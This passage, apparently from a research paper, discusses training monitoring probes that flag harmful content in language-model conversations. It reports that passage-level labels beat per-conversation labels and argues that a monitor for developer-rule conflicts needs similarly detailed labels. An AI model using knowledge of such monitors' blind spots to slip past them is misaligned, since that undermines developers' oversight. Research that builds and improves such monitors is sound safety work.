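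The production systems also had more training data than anyone has assembled for conflicts. Alfano and colleagues used about a million labelled passages, and accuracy was still improving at that size. They labelled each passage separately because a probe trained with one label per conversation was good at finding harmful conversations but poor at finding the harmful part. On requests, that probe's partial ROC area was 0.64, compared with 0.90 for a probe trained on labelled passages. This measure counts only false-positive rates up to 10% and is scaled so that chance is 0.5. A conflict monitor would need labels at least this detailed, with one for whether the request conflicts with the developer's rule and another for whether the answer breaks it.
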